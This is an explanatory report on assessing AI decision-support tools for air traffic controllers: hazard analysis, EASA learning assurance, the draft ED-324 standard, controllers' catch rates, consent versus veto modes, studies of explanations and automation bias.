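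*Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone oversight experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash than those with a meaningful choice. The experiment measured perceived responsibility for a simulated crash, which differs from legal liability or the findings of an accident inquiry. Still, the result suggests that naming someone as responsible may not be enough to make that person feel and act responsible.

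Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible, and that effective oversight requires only fitting intentions in addition. On this view, a provider cannot count a controller as a safeguard against an error that the controller has no means of catching. If such an error gets through, the failure began with whoever approved the arrangement. Courts may divide legal liability differently, but a provider can apply this reasoning before the tool goes live.

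IFATCA says that until the law is clearer, controllers should be free not to use an AI tool. That is workable for a tool that only gives advice at one position. It is much harder if the provider has raised the sector's limit because of the tool, since declining to use it would leave the controller overloaded, just as a DIRC failure would.

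## Assessing how much safety may depend on the controller

A safety engineer has to estimate how often a tool's errors will reach an aircraft before the provider relies on controllers to catch those errors or raises a sector's traffic limit because of the tool. The engineer starts by describing plainly what the tool is for.

In an invented example, a tool recommends level changes and turns to planning controllers in a high-altitude sector to resolve conflicts predicted 4 to 15 minutes ahead. Its operating conditions are the traffic, airspace, weather and data for which the developer designed and tested it: at most 20 aircraft in the sector, radar tracks less than 15 seconds old and no thunderstorm within 30 miles of the recommended path. Any accuracy figure for the tool applies only under those conditions.

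EASA's 2024 guidance separates the conditions that a model can handle from the wider conditions in which the whole tool must stay safe. Controllers will still have the hypothetical tool switched on when a storm arrives, so a part of it other than the model has to detect the storm and withhold recommendations. Checking whether inputs are within the model's limits is fairly simple for an aircraft count but much harder for video, which tower tools like Aimee use. Even with simple inputs, checking each one separately can miss a problem, because a full sector and an unusually strong wind may each be within range although the model was never trained on the two together.

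### Hazards and their severity

The engineer then works through the ways the tool could fail, preferably with controllers. Any list of hazards for a tool of this kind would include these four. The requirements in the last column are examples, not standards.

| Hazard | What happens | Possible effect | Requirement it could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed conflict | The tool shows nothing for two flights that will pass 3 miles apart at the same level | Controllers find the conflict late, or a safety alert does | The tool finds a stated share of conflicts at least 6 minutes ahead |
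| False conflict | The tool reports a conflict between flights that would pass 12 miles apart | Needless turns and radio calls, and less attention to the next warning | A cap on false conflicts per hour |
| Resolution that creates a second conflict | A turn clears one jet and points the flight at another | The controller's own instruction creates the danger | A separate check of every proposed path against all traffic |
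| Loss of the tool at peak traffic | Recommendations stop with 20 aircraft in the sector | Workload jumps and controllers may miss conflicts | A traffic limit that controllers can handle unaided, or a tested way to cut traffic fast |

In aviation safety assessment, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure must be. Under Regulation 2017/373, a provider of air traffic services sets safety criteria for a change and compares the change's estimated risk with them, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. EASA's benchmark is that an AI tool should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system. This benchmark works for a new conflict detector, which can be compared with the old one, but a tool that does something no earlier system did has no obvious equivalent.

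An engineer's severity rating for a software failure depends on what the engineer assumes about the controller. If the tool misses a conflict, the failure is minor when the planning controller still searches for conflicts independently, but serious when the provider has raised the sector's traffic limit because it expects the tool to do the searching. The engineer cannot choose between these severity classes without watching how controllers work.

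A firm that sells forecasts or data to the control centre may have a narrower task. Providers of services other than air traffic services carry out a "safety support assessment", which shows that the service behaves as specified and only as specified. A traffic forecast could pass with a specified error of 8 flights an hour. The provider that uses the forecast has to assess whether controllers can work safely with an error of that size.

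### A hazard analysis for go-around predictions

SafeOPS, a European research project, built prototype models to predict go-arounds, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. These happen on about 3 in 1,000 approaches in Europe and are usually routine. They become difficult when the controller has just cleared another aircraft to take off and the two paths converge. An early prediction would let the controller hold the departure.

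*Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team assessed the idea. They identified which of the controller's tasks a prediction would affect, such as managing the runway and watching separation. They then placed those tasks in an existing European model of how accidents develop and worked out how each element of the model would change. Controllers would have more time, a fuller picture of the traffic and a steadier workload.

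The analysis also found new hazards that can arise without a software fault. A controller might take the lack of a go-around prediction to mean that the inbound aircraft will certainly land, and clear a departure. Or a controller might cancel a take-off clearance because the tool predicted a go-around, which raises the risk that the departing aircraft runs off the runway.

Suppose, for illustration, that 3 of 1,000 approaches end in go-arounds, and that the tool predicts 2 of them but also gives 10 false warnings. Ten of its 12 warnings are then wrong, while 987 of the 988 approaches without a warning end in a landing. A controller would learn from experience to doubt the warnings and rely on their absence, which is the opposite of what the designers intended.

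Beller and colleagues judged the drawbacks highly unlikely, but the risk modelling did not use the models' measured performance. The team left a thorough investigation of reliability and a full safety assessment for later work.

Some controllers told Beller and colleagues early on that they would be happy with a fast, reliable detector of go-arounds already under way, because pilots fly the aircraft first and report the go-around some time later. This may be the project's most practical finding, although it weakens the case for predicting go-arounds with AI. Beller and colleagues still saw benefits in prediction but accepted that a detector would be easier to implement, and their first guideline for developers is to look for a solution without AI. An engineer who does this at the start may avoid having to prove anything about a learned model.

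### Learning assurance

Safety engineers normally assign a conventional program an assurance level instead of estimating the probability that it will fail. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce that the code meets its requirements. European providers use software assurance levels (SWAL) from 4 to 1, with 1 the strictest, and assign stricter levels to programs whose failure could do more harm.

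Much of that evidence consists of tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, which nobody can do for a learned model. EASA instead uses learning assurance, which is evidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs as required on unseen data. Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down one side and testing up the other. EASA draws a W because the data and training need their own cycle of work and checking.

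The evidence about data covers where it came from, how accurately people or programs labelled it, whether it represents all the operating conditions and whether the developer kept the test data separate from the training data. The SafeOPS team, for example, wrote an algorithm to label past approaches as landings or go-arounds, then inspected samples of the go-arounds by eye to find mislabelled landings. Mislabelled go-arounds would be almost impossible to find this way among the huge number of landings, so the team compared its go-around totals for certain months with a service provider's own count.

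The evidence about training includes the type of model the developer chose, the measure of error that training minimised, and how that measure relates to safety. For example, a model trained to minimise the average error in predicted altitude may do well overall but badly on the few steep climbs that cause conflicts. Developers must also confirm that the model behaves the same after they convert it to run on the control centre's computers.

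A model usually makes more errors on new traffic than on its training data. The developer has to estimate this generalisation gap, which is the hardest part of the assessment. The estimate connects learning assurance to the ordinary safety assessment. EASA expects the measured error rate, with a margin for the gap, to give a conservative estimate of how often each failure will occur, which the engineer compares with the safety criteria. If the margin is too large to be useful, the developer can constrain the training further or the engineer can change the design around the model. EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs more investigation.

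It also distinguishes two sources of uncertainty that need different remedies. If the training data include too few flights in strong winds, the developer can add more. If radar measurements are noisy, more data of the same quality will not remove the noise, so the engineer has to allow for it elsewhere, for instance with a wider margin between aircraft.

For now, EASA says it will accept only applications whose AI components contain nothing at SWAL 1 or 2, because it has little operational experience with the guidance and lacks agreed methods for some of the hardest objectives. Developers also may not claim a reduced level for an item inside an AI component. If the hazard analysis puts a model at SWAL 2, the project therefore has to change the design, for example by adding a conventional checker outside the AI component, or justify a lower level for the model by arguing that controllers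 will catch its errors. The argument costs much less than the checker, so a project under pressure has a reason to be optimistic about how well controllers will catch errors.

### ED-324, the unfinished standard

EASA's guidance is not binding or complete, and many developers are waiting for an industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE and SAE International, which write aviation standards, are preparing it through a joint committee created in 2019. The standard would give developers and regulators an agreed process for building and assuring aeronautical systems that contain machine learning, both on the ground and in aircraft.

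The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. As of October 2026, however, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, due on December 31, 2026. Companion reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error that suits resolution tools, are planned for June 2027.

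A provider can use the draft to organise its evidence, but a supplier that advertises "compliance with ED-324" before publication is claiming to meet a text that could change. The provider should ask which draft the supplier used and which parts of it the evidence covers.

### What a catch rate is worth

Suppose the invented resolution tool makes 2,000 recommendations a day across a control centre and 1 in 1,000 is unsafe. All the figures that follow are invented too. The number of unsafe recommendations that get past controllers each day is:

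recommendations × share unsafe × share that controllers miss

The tool produces two unsafe recommendations a day. If controllers catch 95% of them, one gets through every ten days. If they catch 70%, six get through every ten days, because the share they miss rises from 5% to 30%. To get back to one every ten days by improving the model, the developer would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6,000.

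Proving such an improvement takes a lot of testing. As a rule of thumb, if a test of n independent cases finds no failures, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in n. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 3,000 independent cases without a failure, and showing one below 1 in 6,000 takes 18,000. The tool would generate 18,000 recommendations in nine days, but they would not all be independent because they would come from similar summer traffic, and someone would have to judge whether each one was safe.

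The catch rate is no easier to establish. If an engineer plants 20 unsafe recommendations in a simulation and controllers catch 19, the measured catch rate is 95%. With so few cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 75%, which would let five times as many errors through. A catch also counts only if it comes in time to stop the instruction or correct it safely, so the test has to record when the controller noticed each error.

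The executive controller may spot an unsafe instruction before it leads to a collision, and if not, safety alerts and TCAS may still prevent one. The provider needs these defences for errors that nobody foresaw, including its controllers' own. If an assessment relies on them to justify accepting a known weakness in a new tool, less protection remains for everything else.

### Why the catch rate depends on the model

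The formula multiplies the model's error rate by the controllers' miss rate as if the two were independent, but they are connected in at least three ways.

The controller and the tool use the same radar and flight data. If a controller clears a flight from 32,000 to 34,000 feet but nobody enters the change, the tool plans around the old level and the label on the screen still shows it. The controller who gave the clearance may remember it, but a colleague who took over five minutes ago has no reason to doubt the label.

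Over ten days the tool makes 20 unsafe recommendations. Suppose 4 of them come from wrong data that controllers also see, and controllers catch only one in five of those. They still catch 95% of the other 16. About 4 unsafe recommendations then get through, compared with 1 if controllers caught 95% of all 20, even though they are just as careful as before. A simulation with perfect data would not have shown this increase, so the engineer should plant errors in the shared data as well as in the recommendations.

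Controllers become less vigilant when a tool is reliable. Pham, Ali and colleagues, in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, warn of automation bias when trust in a tool is too high. If 40 controllers share the 2,000 recommendations, each sees 50 a shift and meets an unsafe one about once in 20 shifts. With a model six times as accurate, each meets one about once in 120 shifts, which is more than half a year's work. If their catch rate falls from 95% to 70% over that time, as many unsafe instructions get through as before the improvement. The drop may be smaller, but an assessment that combines the new model's accuracy with the old catch rate leaves out any such drop. Approving any later version of the model therefore requires redoing the calculation.

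EASA's 2024 guidance says that systems with the potential to create over-reliance are not acceptable in aviation. This makes more sense as a requirement that the developer and provider test for over-reliance and keep it under control, since a literal reading would exclude almost any tool good enough to be worth using.

Errors and workload also rise together. An average of 2 unsafe recommendations a day might mean almost none for a week and then 15 on one stormy afternoon, when controllers have the least time to examine them. EASA notes that such error estimates are averages and suggests finding the operating conditions where errors concentrate. The engineer can then measure the catch rate under those conditions.

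EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, suggests asking whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For the invented tool, a cautious engineer would assume a catch rate of about 70% in the assessment until measurements with the provider's own controllers justified a higher one. Regulation 2017/373 also requires the provider to specify, as part of the assessment, how it will monitor whether the service still meets the safety criteria. If the case for launch relies on a catch rate, the provider needs to decide how to measure that rate and set a threshold for it before the first shift.

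### Checkers, limits and human review

A rule-based checker is a conventional program that compares each recommended path with all other traffic and blocks it if separation would fall below the minimum. Engineers can assure it to a stricter level than EASA currently accepts for a model. The provider pays to build it, assure it and update it whenever the airspace changes. It will also block some good advice because it needs a margin for uncertainty. If it rejects 2% of safe recommendations, controllers lose about 40 a day.

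The errors a checker misses depend largely on its inputs. In the earlier example, a tool overestimated a freighter's climb rate on a hot day. A checker that took its climb rates from the same performance table would have approved the climb. Pham and colleagues recommend a backup that uses "a different algorithm or data source", but a different algorithm helps only when the model mishandles correct data. If the data is wrong, the backup needs a different source.

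Of the 20 unsafe recommendations, a checker that uses the same flight data might stop all 16 that come from the model's own errors and pass all 4 that come from wrong data. Controllers would catch about 1 of those 4, so about 3 would get past both. The checker and the controllers each stop 80% of the 20 when working alone, so if their misses were unrelated, fewer than 1 would get past both. Under EASA's guidance, developers who duplicate a function should check that the supposedly independent items have uncorrelated errors. Here, comparing the level in the flight data with the level the pilot has set on the autopilot, which many aircraft transmit, could help more than a second algorithm.

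Limiting what the tool may propose is cheaper. The provider could restrict it to turns of up to 20 degrees and level changes of up to 2,000 feet, and block all recommendations within 4 minutes of a predicted loss of separation. Such limits make the tool's behaviour easier to test and its mistakes easier to correct, since a small turn leaves more time to notice an error than a large one. But they also rule out some good solutions and still allow unsafe ones, since even a 15-degree turn can lead into another aircraft's path. If the limits stop the tool from making recommendations in storms, controllers lose its help just as their workload peaks, so the engineer has to treat this as a loss of the tool.

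Controllers can take account of things that neither software defence can, such as a pilot's recent request to avoid turbulence or signs that the next sector is struggling. But reviewing 2,000 recommendations a day at 10 seconds each takes about five and a half hours of their attention. They are least likely to catch errors that look plausible and errors in shared data. Pham and colleagues suggest displaying safety checks beside each recommendation, which gives the controller something to verify, though a busy controller who sees "no conflicts found" might not look for any.

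In its 2026 paper, EASA says that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for its use, if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. A 10-second look at the same screen is not full and independent verification. The safety requirement "controllers shall catch 95% of unsafe recommendations" is also unusable, because controllers cannot comply with it by trying harder. The engineer has to turn it into things the provider can supply, such as a minimum time to review each recommendation, a display of the data behind it and regular practice with planted errors.

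The four hazards call for different combinations of defences. A checker is well suited to catching a resolution that creates a second conflict, with controllers as the second defence. The provider can rely mostly on controllers to catch false conflicts, as long as there are few enough to examine. When the tool misses a conflict, there is no recommendation to review or check, so the provider needs a separate detector, perhaps the older software it already runs, or controllers who still search for conflicts themselves. When the tool stops at peak traffic, none of the three defences helps, because there are no recommendations to block, limit or review. As with DIRC, safety then depends on how many aircraft the provider allowed into the sector.

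## How controllers judge a recommendation in real time

A catch rate sums up many separate judgements, and a controller may have less than a minute for each. In an invented example, two jets are flying toward each other at 35,000 feet, each at 450 knots. The westbound jet would normally fly at another level, but its crew asked for this one to escape turbulence. The tool predicts a conflict and recommends that the eastbound jet turn 30 degrees to the right. Before giving that instruction, the controller needs to know whether the conflict is real, whether the turn would solve it and whether it would send the jet toward another hazard.

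### The label and the evidence around it

The SafeTeam Consortium's *Human factors design principles for an en-route digital assistant* (2023) describes the display of one such tool, DataBeacon's Victor5. It draws an orange line between any two aircraft that it predicts will pass within 9 nautical miles of each other. A label on the line shows their current distance, their minimum distance and the time until they reach that minimum or lose standard separation, whichever comes first. Victor5 also highlights the aircraft that will cross first and marks in green the flights that it predicts will cross the sector without a conflict. Eight minutes before the two jets would meet, the label would show a current distance of 120 miles, a minimum distance of 0 miles and 7 minutes 40 seconds until they lose separation.

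Thirteen controllers and supervisors tried Victor5 for three weeks on their own computers and tablets, with live traffic data but outside a control room. Most liked the conflict warnings, and nine thought the number of warnings was about right. Some wanted to enter their own instructions to pilots and have the tool use flight plans. When a pilot has accepted a new level but the aircraft hasn't started to climb, the tool can keep warning of a conflict the controller has already solved if the instruction hasn't been entered.

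Controllers therefore compare the tool's output with other evidence. Gaube and colleagues describe them watching predictions and alerts directly, looking out for unusual information such as an unexpected weather warning, and checking for discrepancies with messages from ground staff and with flight strips, which are paper or electronic records of a flight's route, level and instructions.

| Cue | What it can reveal | Its weakness |
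|---|---|---|
| Radar picture | The position, level and direction of both jets, and other traffic near the proposed path | The tool probably uses the same radar data |
| Flight strips | Levels and headings that controllers have already assigned | They are wrong if nobody entered the last instruction |
| Pilot reports | Storms, turbulence and what the crew is able or willing to do | Asking takes radio time |
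| Planning controller | Agreements with the next sector and traffic about to arrive | The planner may be busy, or may be relying on the same tool |

A cue is most useful when it gives the controller information the tool lacks. The westbound crew, for example, can say whether they still need to avoid turbulence. If they don't, the controller can send them back to their normal level and neither jet has to turn.

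### Weighing the risk

According to Gaube and colleagues, controllers assess risk largely by recognising patterns. They notice when a recommendation departs from normal practice in the sector or what pilots usually do, or conflicts with local airspace constraints. They also consider how sure they are of their own judgement, how reliable the tool has been recently and how much other work they have.

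Controllers can't examine every recommendation from scratch, so a tool's recent record is useful. But a good record in clear weather is weak evidence that a recommendation beside a thunderstorm is sound.

The possible errors also differ in severity. If the conflict turns out not to be real, a 30-degree turn held for 80 seconds, followed by an equal turn back to the original track, adds less than 3 miles to the eastbound jet's flight. The turn also takes radio time and attention, but a controller can usually spare both. If the conflict is real and the turn points the jet at a third aircraft, the instruction itself creates the danger. So a controller who has time for only one check should normally look for other traffic near the proposed path, even if she isn't sure the conflict exists.

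If a controller is thinking of rejecting the recommendation and doing nothing, the most important question becomes whether the conflict is real, because she would be relying entirely on the answer.

### Six options

Gaube and colleagues list six options. In the terminology used for SMART and the other tools, modifying or rejecting a recommendation is an override.

| Option | When it makes sense | What it costs |
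|---|---|---|
| Accept | The turn solves the conflict and the new path is clear | If the tool is wrong, the controller's own instruction carries the error to the pilot |
| Modify | The idea is sound but a detail is not | The changed path needs a new check |
| Reject | The conflict isn't real, or the controller has a better solution | A real conflict remains until she solves it herself |
| Seek verification | A pilot, colleague or supervisor can settle a specific doubt | The jets keep closing while she waits |
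| Disable the function | The tool is making a serious error that is likely to recur | Controllers lose its good advice as well |
| Escalate or log | Someone else needs to repair or investigate the tool | It does nothing about the current conflict |

Accepting the recommendation is often the right choice. If the turn is safe, a slightly shorter route may not be worth another 30 seconds of thought while other pilots are waiting. Accepting also leaves the controller more time to watch whether the turn takes effect.

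Small changes to a recommendation can matter, even when they look like a cautious compromise. At 450 knots, an aircraft that turns 30 degrees moves 5 miles to the side of its original track in about 80 seconds. If the controller halves the turn to 15 degrees, perhaps to inconvenience the crew less, the same 5 miles takes about 155 seconds. The tool's calculation doesn't apply to the changed turn, so the controller has to check it herself unless the tool can recalculate.

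Rejecting a recommendation makes most sense when the controller has information that the tool lacks. Gaube and colleagues list such missing information, along with controllers' preferences, among the known causes of poor resolutions. But if the conflict is real, the controller still needs another solution, ideally before she rejects the first.

When the controller checks a recommendation with someone else, her question should be specific enough that the answer could change her decision. For example, she could ask the westbound crew, "Can you accept 34,000 feet now?" Asking a colleague whether the recommendation "looks all right" is less useful, because the colleague may look at the same label and agree.

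Disabling a function or reporting a fault protects later flights, so the controller should deal with the two jets first unless the tool is interfering with her work. Air traffic control systems already record controllers' actions and voice communications, so when she rejects a recommendation she only needs to add the reason, in a note as short as "turn led into storm".

### An illustrative time budget

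Like the airliners in the earlier head-on example, the two jets close at 15 nautical miles a minute. The time budget below runs from when the tool displays its recommendation until the jets would otherwise have met. The times for people's actions are invented, and real ones vary with the traffic, the crew and the radio frequency.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice and read the recommendation | 15 seconds |
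| Make a basic check of the two jets and nearby traffic | 20 seconds |
| Wait for a gap on the radio and give the instruction | 20 seconds |
| Hear the pilot's readback | 5 seconds |
| Allow for the pilot to set the heading and the jet to settle into the turn | 20 seconds |
| Gain 5 miles of lateral distance | 80 seconds |
| **Total** | **160 seconds** |
| **Left for further review with 8 minutes' warning** | **320 seconds** |
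| **Left for further review with 3 minutes' warning** | **20 seconds** |

The other steps take 160 seconds in both cases, so the longer warning time leaves 16 times as much time for further review, although it is less than three times the shorter one. A tool that finds conflicts a minute earlier can therefore help controllers more than one that explains them better.

With eight minutes' warning, the planning controller can ask the next sector about another level, or the executive controller can ask the westbound crew about turbulence. Either can also wait to see whether the conflict develops, since a prediction eight minutes ahead is less certain than one three minutes ahead. But the last four steps in the time budget take 125 seconds, so the executive controller has to start looking for a gap on the radio by the time the jets are about 31 miles apart.

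With three minutes' warning, ordinary problems can use up the 20-second margin. If the pilot reads back the wrong heading, correcting it might take 15 seconds. If another transmission then blocks the frequency for 10 seconds, the jets pass slightly less than 5 miles apart.

A climb may separate the aircraft faster than the turn. At 1,500 feet a minute, a jet climbs 1,000 feet in 40 seconds, half the time the turn needs. If the jet can climb at that rate and the level above is free, choosing the climb gives the controller 60 seconds for further review instead of 20. A tool designed for short warnings should therefore account for how long each manoeuvre takes to provide separation, as well as how much distance it adds to the flight.

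The budget also assumes that the controller can give this conflict her full attention. If other aircraft take up two-thirds of her time, the 320 seconds shrink to less than two minutes and the 20 seconds to about seven. A provider that wants controllers to review recommendations carefully has to measure the time available in busy traffic, when they are also handling calls from other aircraft.

### Consent or veto

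The provider also has to decide what happens if the controller doesn't respond. The SafeTeam Consortium uses a ten-level scale of automation that includes the two main arrangements. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, the computer carries out its suggestion unless a person vetoes it within a limited time.

If the controller is too busy to respond, a consent system leaves the two jets flying towards each other, while a veto system turns one of them without anyone having checked the new path. Under a consent system, an unsafe recommendation can't reach an aircraft unless a person agrees to it. A veto system saves the time that approval takes and can act when a person has missed the problem, but a controller who has not yet read the message appears to have agreed with it.

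*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes CODA, an assistant that researchers at ENAC, the French civil aviation university, and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) designed to take over routine tasks from en-route controllers. In its manual mode, CODA only monitors and informs. In a second mode, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In the third, it announces that it is taking over and gives the controller a short time to object.

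The designers first set that time at 5 seconds. In a workshop in October 2024, experienced controllers called this "much too short" and said 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until CODA had started to carry it out. Only two controllers took part, and nobody measured how many wrong actions controllers would catch in 5, 10 or 15 seconds. But in the illustrative budget, reading the recommendation about the two jets and making a basic check took 35 seconds, and even a 15-second veto period would have expired before the check began.

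CODA's designers avoid this problem by leaving conflict detection and resolution to the controller. CODA may handle a routine change of transponder code, the number that identifies an aircraft on radar. It may also suggest a speed change to keep traffic flowing, but not to keep two aircraft apart. Veyrié and colleagues add that a routine task can be unsuitable at a particular moment. A controller may be deliberately delaying an instruction to keep several landing orders possible, or waiting for a readback, and CODA has no record of either.

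Another weakness of the veto mode is that CODA can switch to it when traffic or workload is high, if it has a reliable enough estimate of the controller's mental state from physiological and other signals. Controllers most need help at these times, but they are also least able to read a message and object within seconds. The arrangement is reasonable for assigning a transponder code, but it would be much harder to defend for turning an aircraft.

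The consortium proposes a form of consent for Victor5 in which a planning controller covering two to four sectors would review its solutions on a separate screen. The planner would then propose each solution to the executive controller, or report that it had already been carried out in coordination with another sector. This arrangement gives the first reviewer more time and keeps the tool off the executive controller's display, but it works only with early warnings. If passing on the recommendation takes 30 seconds, the three-minute case runs 10 seconds over the time available. The executive controller may also assume that the planner has checked everything, including traffic that only the executive controller is following closely.

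On this evidence, requiring consent is the safer arrangement for resolving conflicts, but the provider still needs a rule for unanswered recommendations. For example, the tool could alert the planning controller when nobody has responded after a minute. Without such a rule, requiring consent prevents the tool from giving a bad instruction but doesn't help when everyone has overlooked a real conflict.

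### Advice that matches the controller's own solution

Controllers are more likely to accept advice that resembles what they would have done. MUFASA, an earlier European project, tested this by recording how controllers solved conflicts and later showing them either their own solution or a colleague's different solution to the same conflict, disguised as a machine's advice. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', but they also rejected some of their own. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the advice was bad, or even that the controller would always have disagreed with it.

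MAHALO, a later project, built a machine-learning system that detected and resolved en-route conflicts. The researchers varied its conformance, meaning how closely its advice matched a controller's style, and its transparency, meaning how much the display showed about the solution. The simplest display showed only the proposed path. A second added a diagram of the possible solutions, and a third also added a table of what the system was doing, when, how and why.

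Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, report that conformance had a measurable overall effect in MAHALO, which measured acceptance, agreement, workload and controllers' opinions, but transparency did not. *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a summary from the EU's research information service, CORDIS, likewise says controllers were more open to systems that matched their preferred solutions and didn't add to their workload. They were less willing to accept every solution, or to base decisions on the output without inspecting it first. Neither account gives the number of participants or the size of the effect, so it is unclear how much a provider would gain by tailoring a tool to individual controllers.

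A controller can check a tailored recommendation faster because the solution is familiar, and colleagues can predict what she will do next. But a sector may have several controllers in a day, and a tool that recommends a climb to one and a turn to the next could make handovers harder. Tailored advice could also repeat a controller's bad habits.

### When explanations help

ARTIMATION, another European project, compared three ways of presenting the same kind of advice. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes how 21 participants judged solutions to simulated en-route conflicts. About half were experienced, mostly instructors, and the rest were students close to finishing their training. A genetic algorithm produced the solutions by generating many sets of flight paths, then repeatedly keeping mostly the best ones and recombining them.

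The "black box" display showed only the proposed paths and instructions. A heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would meet another. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and the latest safe version of the manoeuvre. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they wanted and answered questions.

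| Statement, rated from 1 to 5 | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the tool generated it (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why the tool generated it (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
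| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| I would like to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |

The explanations made the solution harder to understand without making the reasons for it clearer. With explanations, participants reported slightly more confidence but less desire to use the tool. The scores are only suggestive, because several of these averages couldn't come from ratings by all 21 participants. They fit a group of nine, in which a one-point change in one person's rating would move the average by 0.11.

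The scores also depend on these particular displays. A different explanation might work better, especially if it answered a question that controllers ask. Fennedy and colleagues note that in a separate ARTIMATION test on delays to take-off times, controllers complained that the explanations did not show why the selected factors mattered to operations.

Fennedy and colleagues instead began by asking controllers why they would want an explanation. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, with an average of 7.8 years' experience, for 2 to 3.5 hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's level. They considered this advice in 11 situations, including the following six.

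| Situation | Would they accept the advice? | Would they want an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| It matches their own view | All eight would | One would, on request |
| They disagree with it | More would reject it than accept it | Half would |
| They doubt a new system | Most would reject it | Five would not |
| They want to learn from it | Five would, two hesitated, one would not | Six would |
| They have to explain a decision to a supervisor | Most found the question inapplicable | Seven would |
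| They have to write a report | Most found the question inapplicable | All eight would |

Controllers most wanted explanations for reports and conversations with supervisors, which they ranked as the least important of the 11 situations. They ranked making sure the advice was safe as the most important. With only eight people, the differences in ranking weren't statistically significant, but the comments support the same conclusion. Several controllers said they had little time for an explanation during live traffic, or no need for one after deciding to reject the advice. Others said an explanation could change their minds if it included something they had missed.

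In these answers, controllers predict what they would want in an imagined situation, and they could behave differently with a real tool. Still, the answers suggest separate designs for live work and later review. For live traffic, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button, an option to switch explanations off, and short messages naming the two aircraft and their headings. A fuller explanation can wait for the replay, when readers have more than 20 seconds.

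### Acceptance is not correctness

Like SMART's acceptance rate, these findings measure how often controllers agree with a tool and don't show that they accept the right advice. In another invented example, a tool gives 100 recommendations, of which 5 are unsafe. With the standard version, controllers accept 70, including 1 unsafe one. The developer then adapts the tool to each controller's style, and they accept 90, including 3 unsafe ones. Acceptance has risen, but three times as many unsafe instructions reach pilots.

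A tool's recommendation can match a controller's own plan without independently confirming it. If a developer trains the tool on past decisions by controllers who tended to underestimate a strong tailwind, the tool may recommend the late turns those controllers would have chosen. A controller who makes the same mistake may then see her own solution on the screen and become more confident in it.

Explanations are unlikely to catch this error if controllers have to ask for them. All eight controllers whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed said they would accept advice that matched their own view, and seven saw no need for an explanation. A controller who is wrong in the same way as the tool has the least reason to press the "Why?" button. Pham and colleagues would display safety checks beside each recommendation without her having to ask. If these checks included the closest distance to any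 third aircraft on the new path, she could compare that figure with the radar picture before speaking to the pilot.

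## Why controllers miss wrong recommendations, and what helps

A controller can have enough time, good data and full authority to reject a bad turn recommended by an aid, and still give it to the pilot. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* distinguishes misuse of an aid (accepting incorrect advice) from disuse (rejecting correct advice). Making controllers more suspicious may reduce misuse but increase disuse, so a provider has to monitor both.

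Automation bias, fading vigilance, loss of the traffic picture, workload and alert fatigue can each lead a controller to miss a wrong recommendation, but they show different signs in the control room and respond to different remedies.

### Automation bias

In a control room, automation bias might show up as approvals two seconds after a recommendation appears, too fast for anyone to have checked the path. If a controller has stopped looking for conflicts the tool hasn't flagged, this leaves almost no trace until a safety alert sounds for two aircraft that she and the tool both missed.

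Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a concept in which pilots share responsibility for separation. The controllers had an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and despite their experience, controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it than with it.

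Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared the effects of missed conflicts and false alarms by an automated aid. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation than manually, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Performance tended to be worse with missed conflicts than with false alarms, though the difference was marginal.

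Performance with an imperfect aid can be worse than with a reliable one but no worse than with no aid. *Separation Management*, an FAA technical note (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), compared imperfect aids with no aid across 12 studies, including a 2010 paper by Rovira and Parasuraman on certified controllers. In that paper, an aid that caught only 67% of conflicts but gave no false alarms made almost no difference to performance (0.07 standard deviations). An aid that caught every conflict but was wrong in a quarter of its alerts improved performance by 0.49 standard deviations, a moderate effect.

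An unchanged average can hide the kind of harm Metzger and Parasuraman found. In an invented example, a tool flags 67 of 100 conflicts.

| Conflicts | Controllers find without the tool | Controllers find with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 67 that the tool flags | 60 | 66 |
| 33 that the tool misses | 30 | 24 |
| **All 100** | **90** | **90** |

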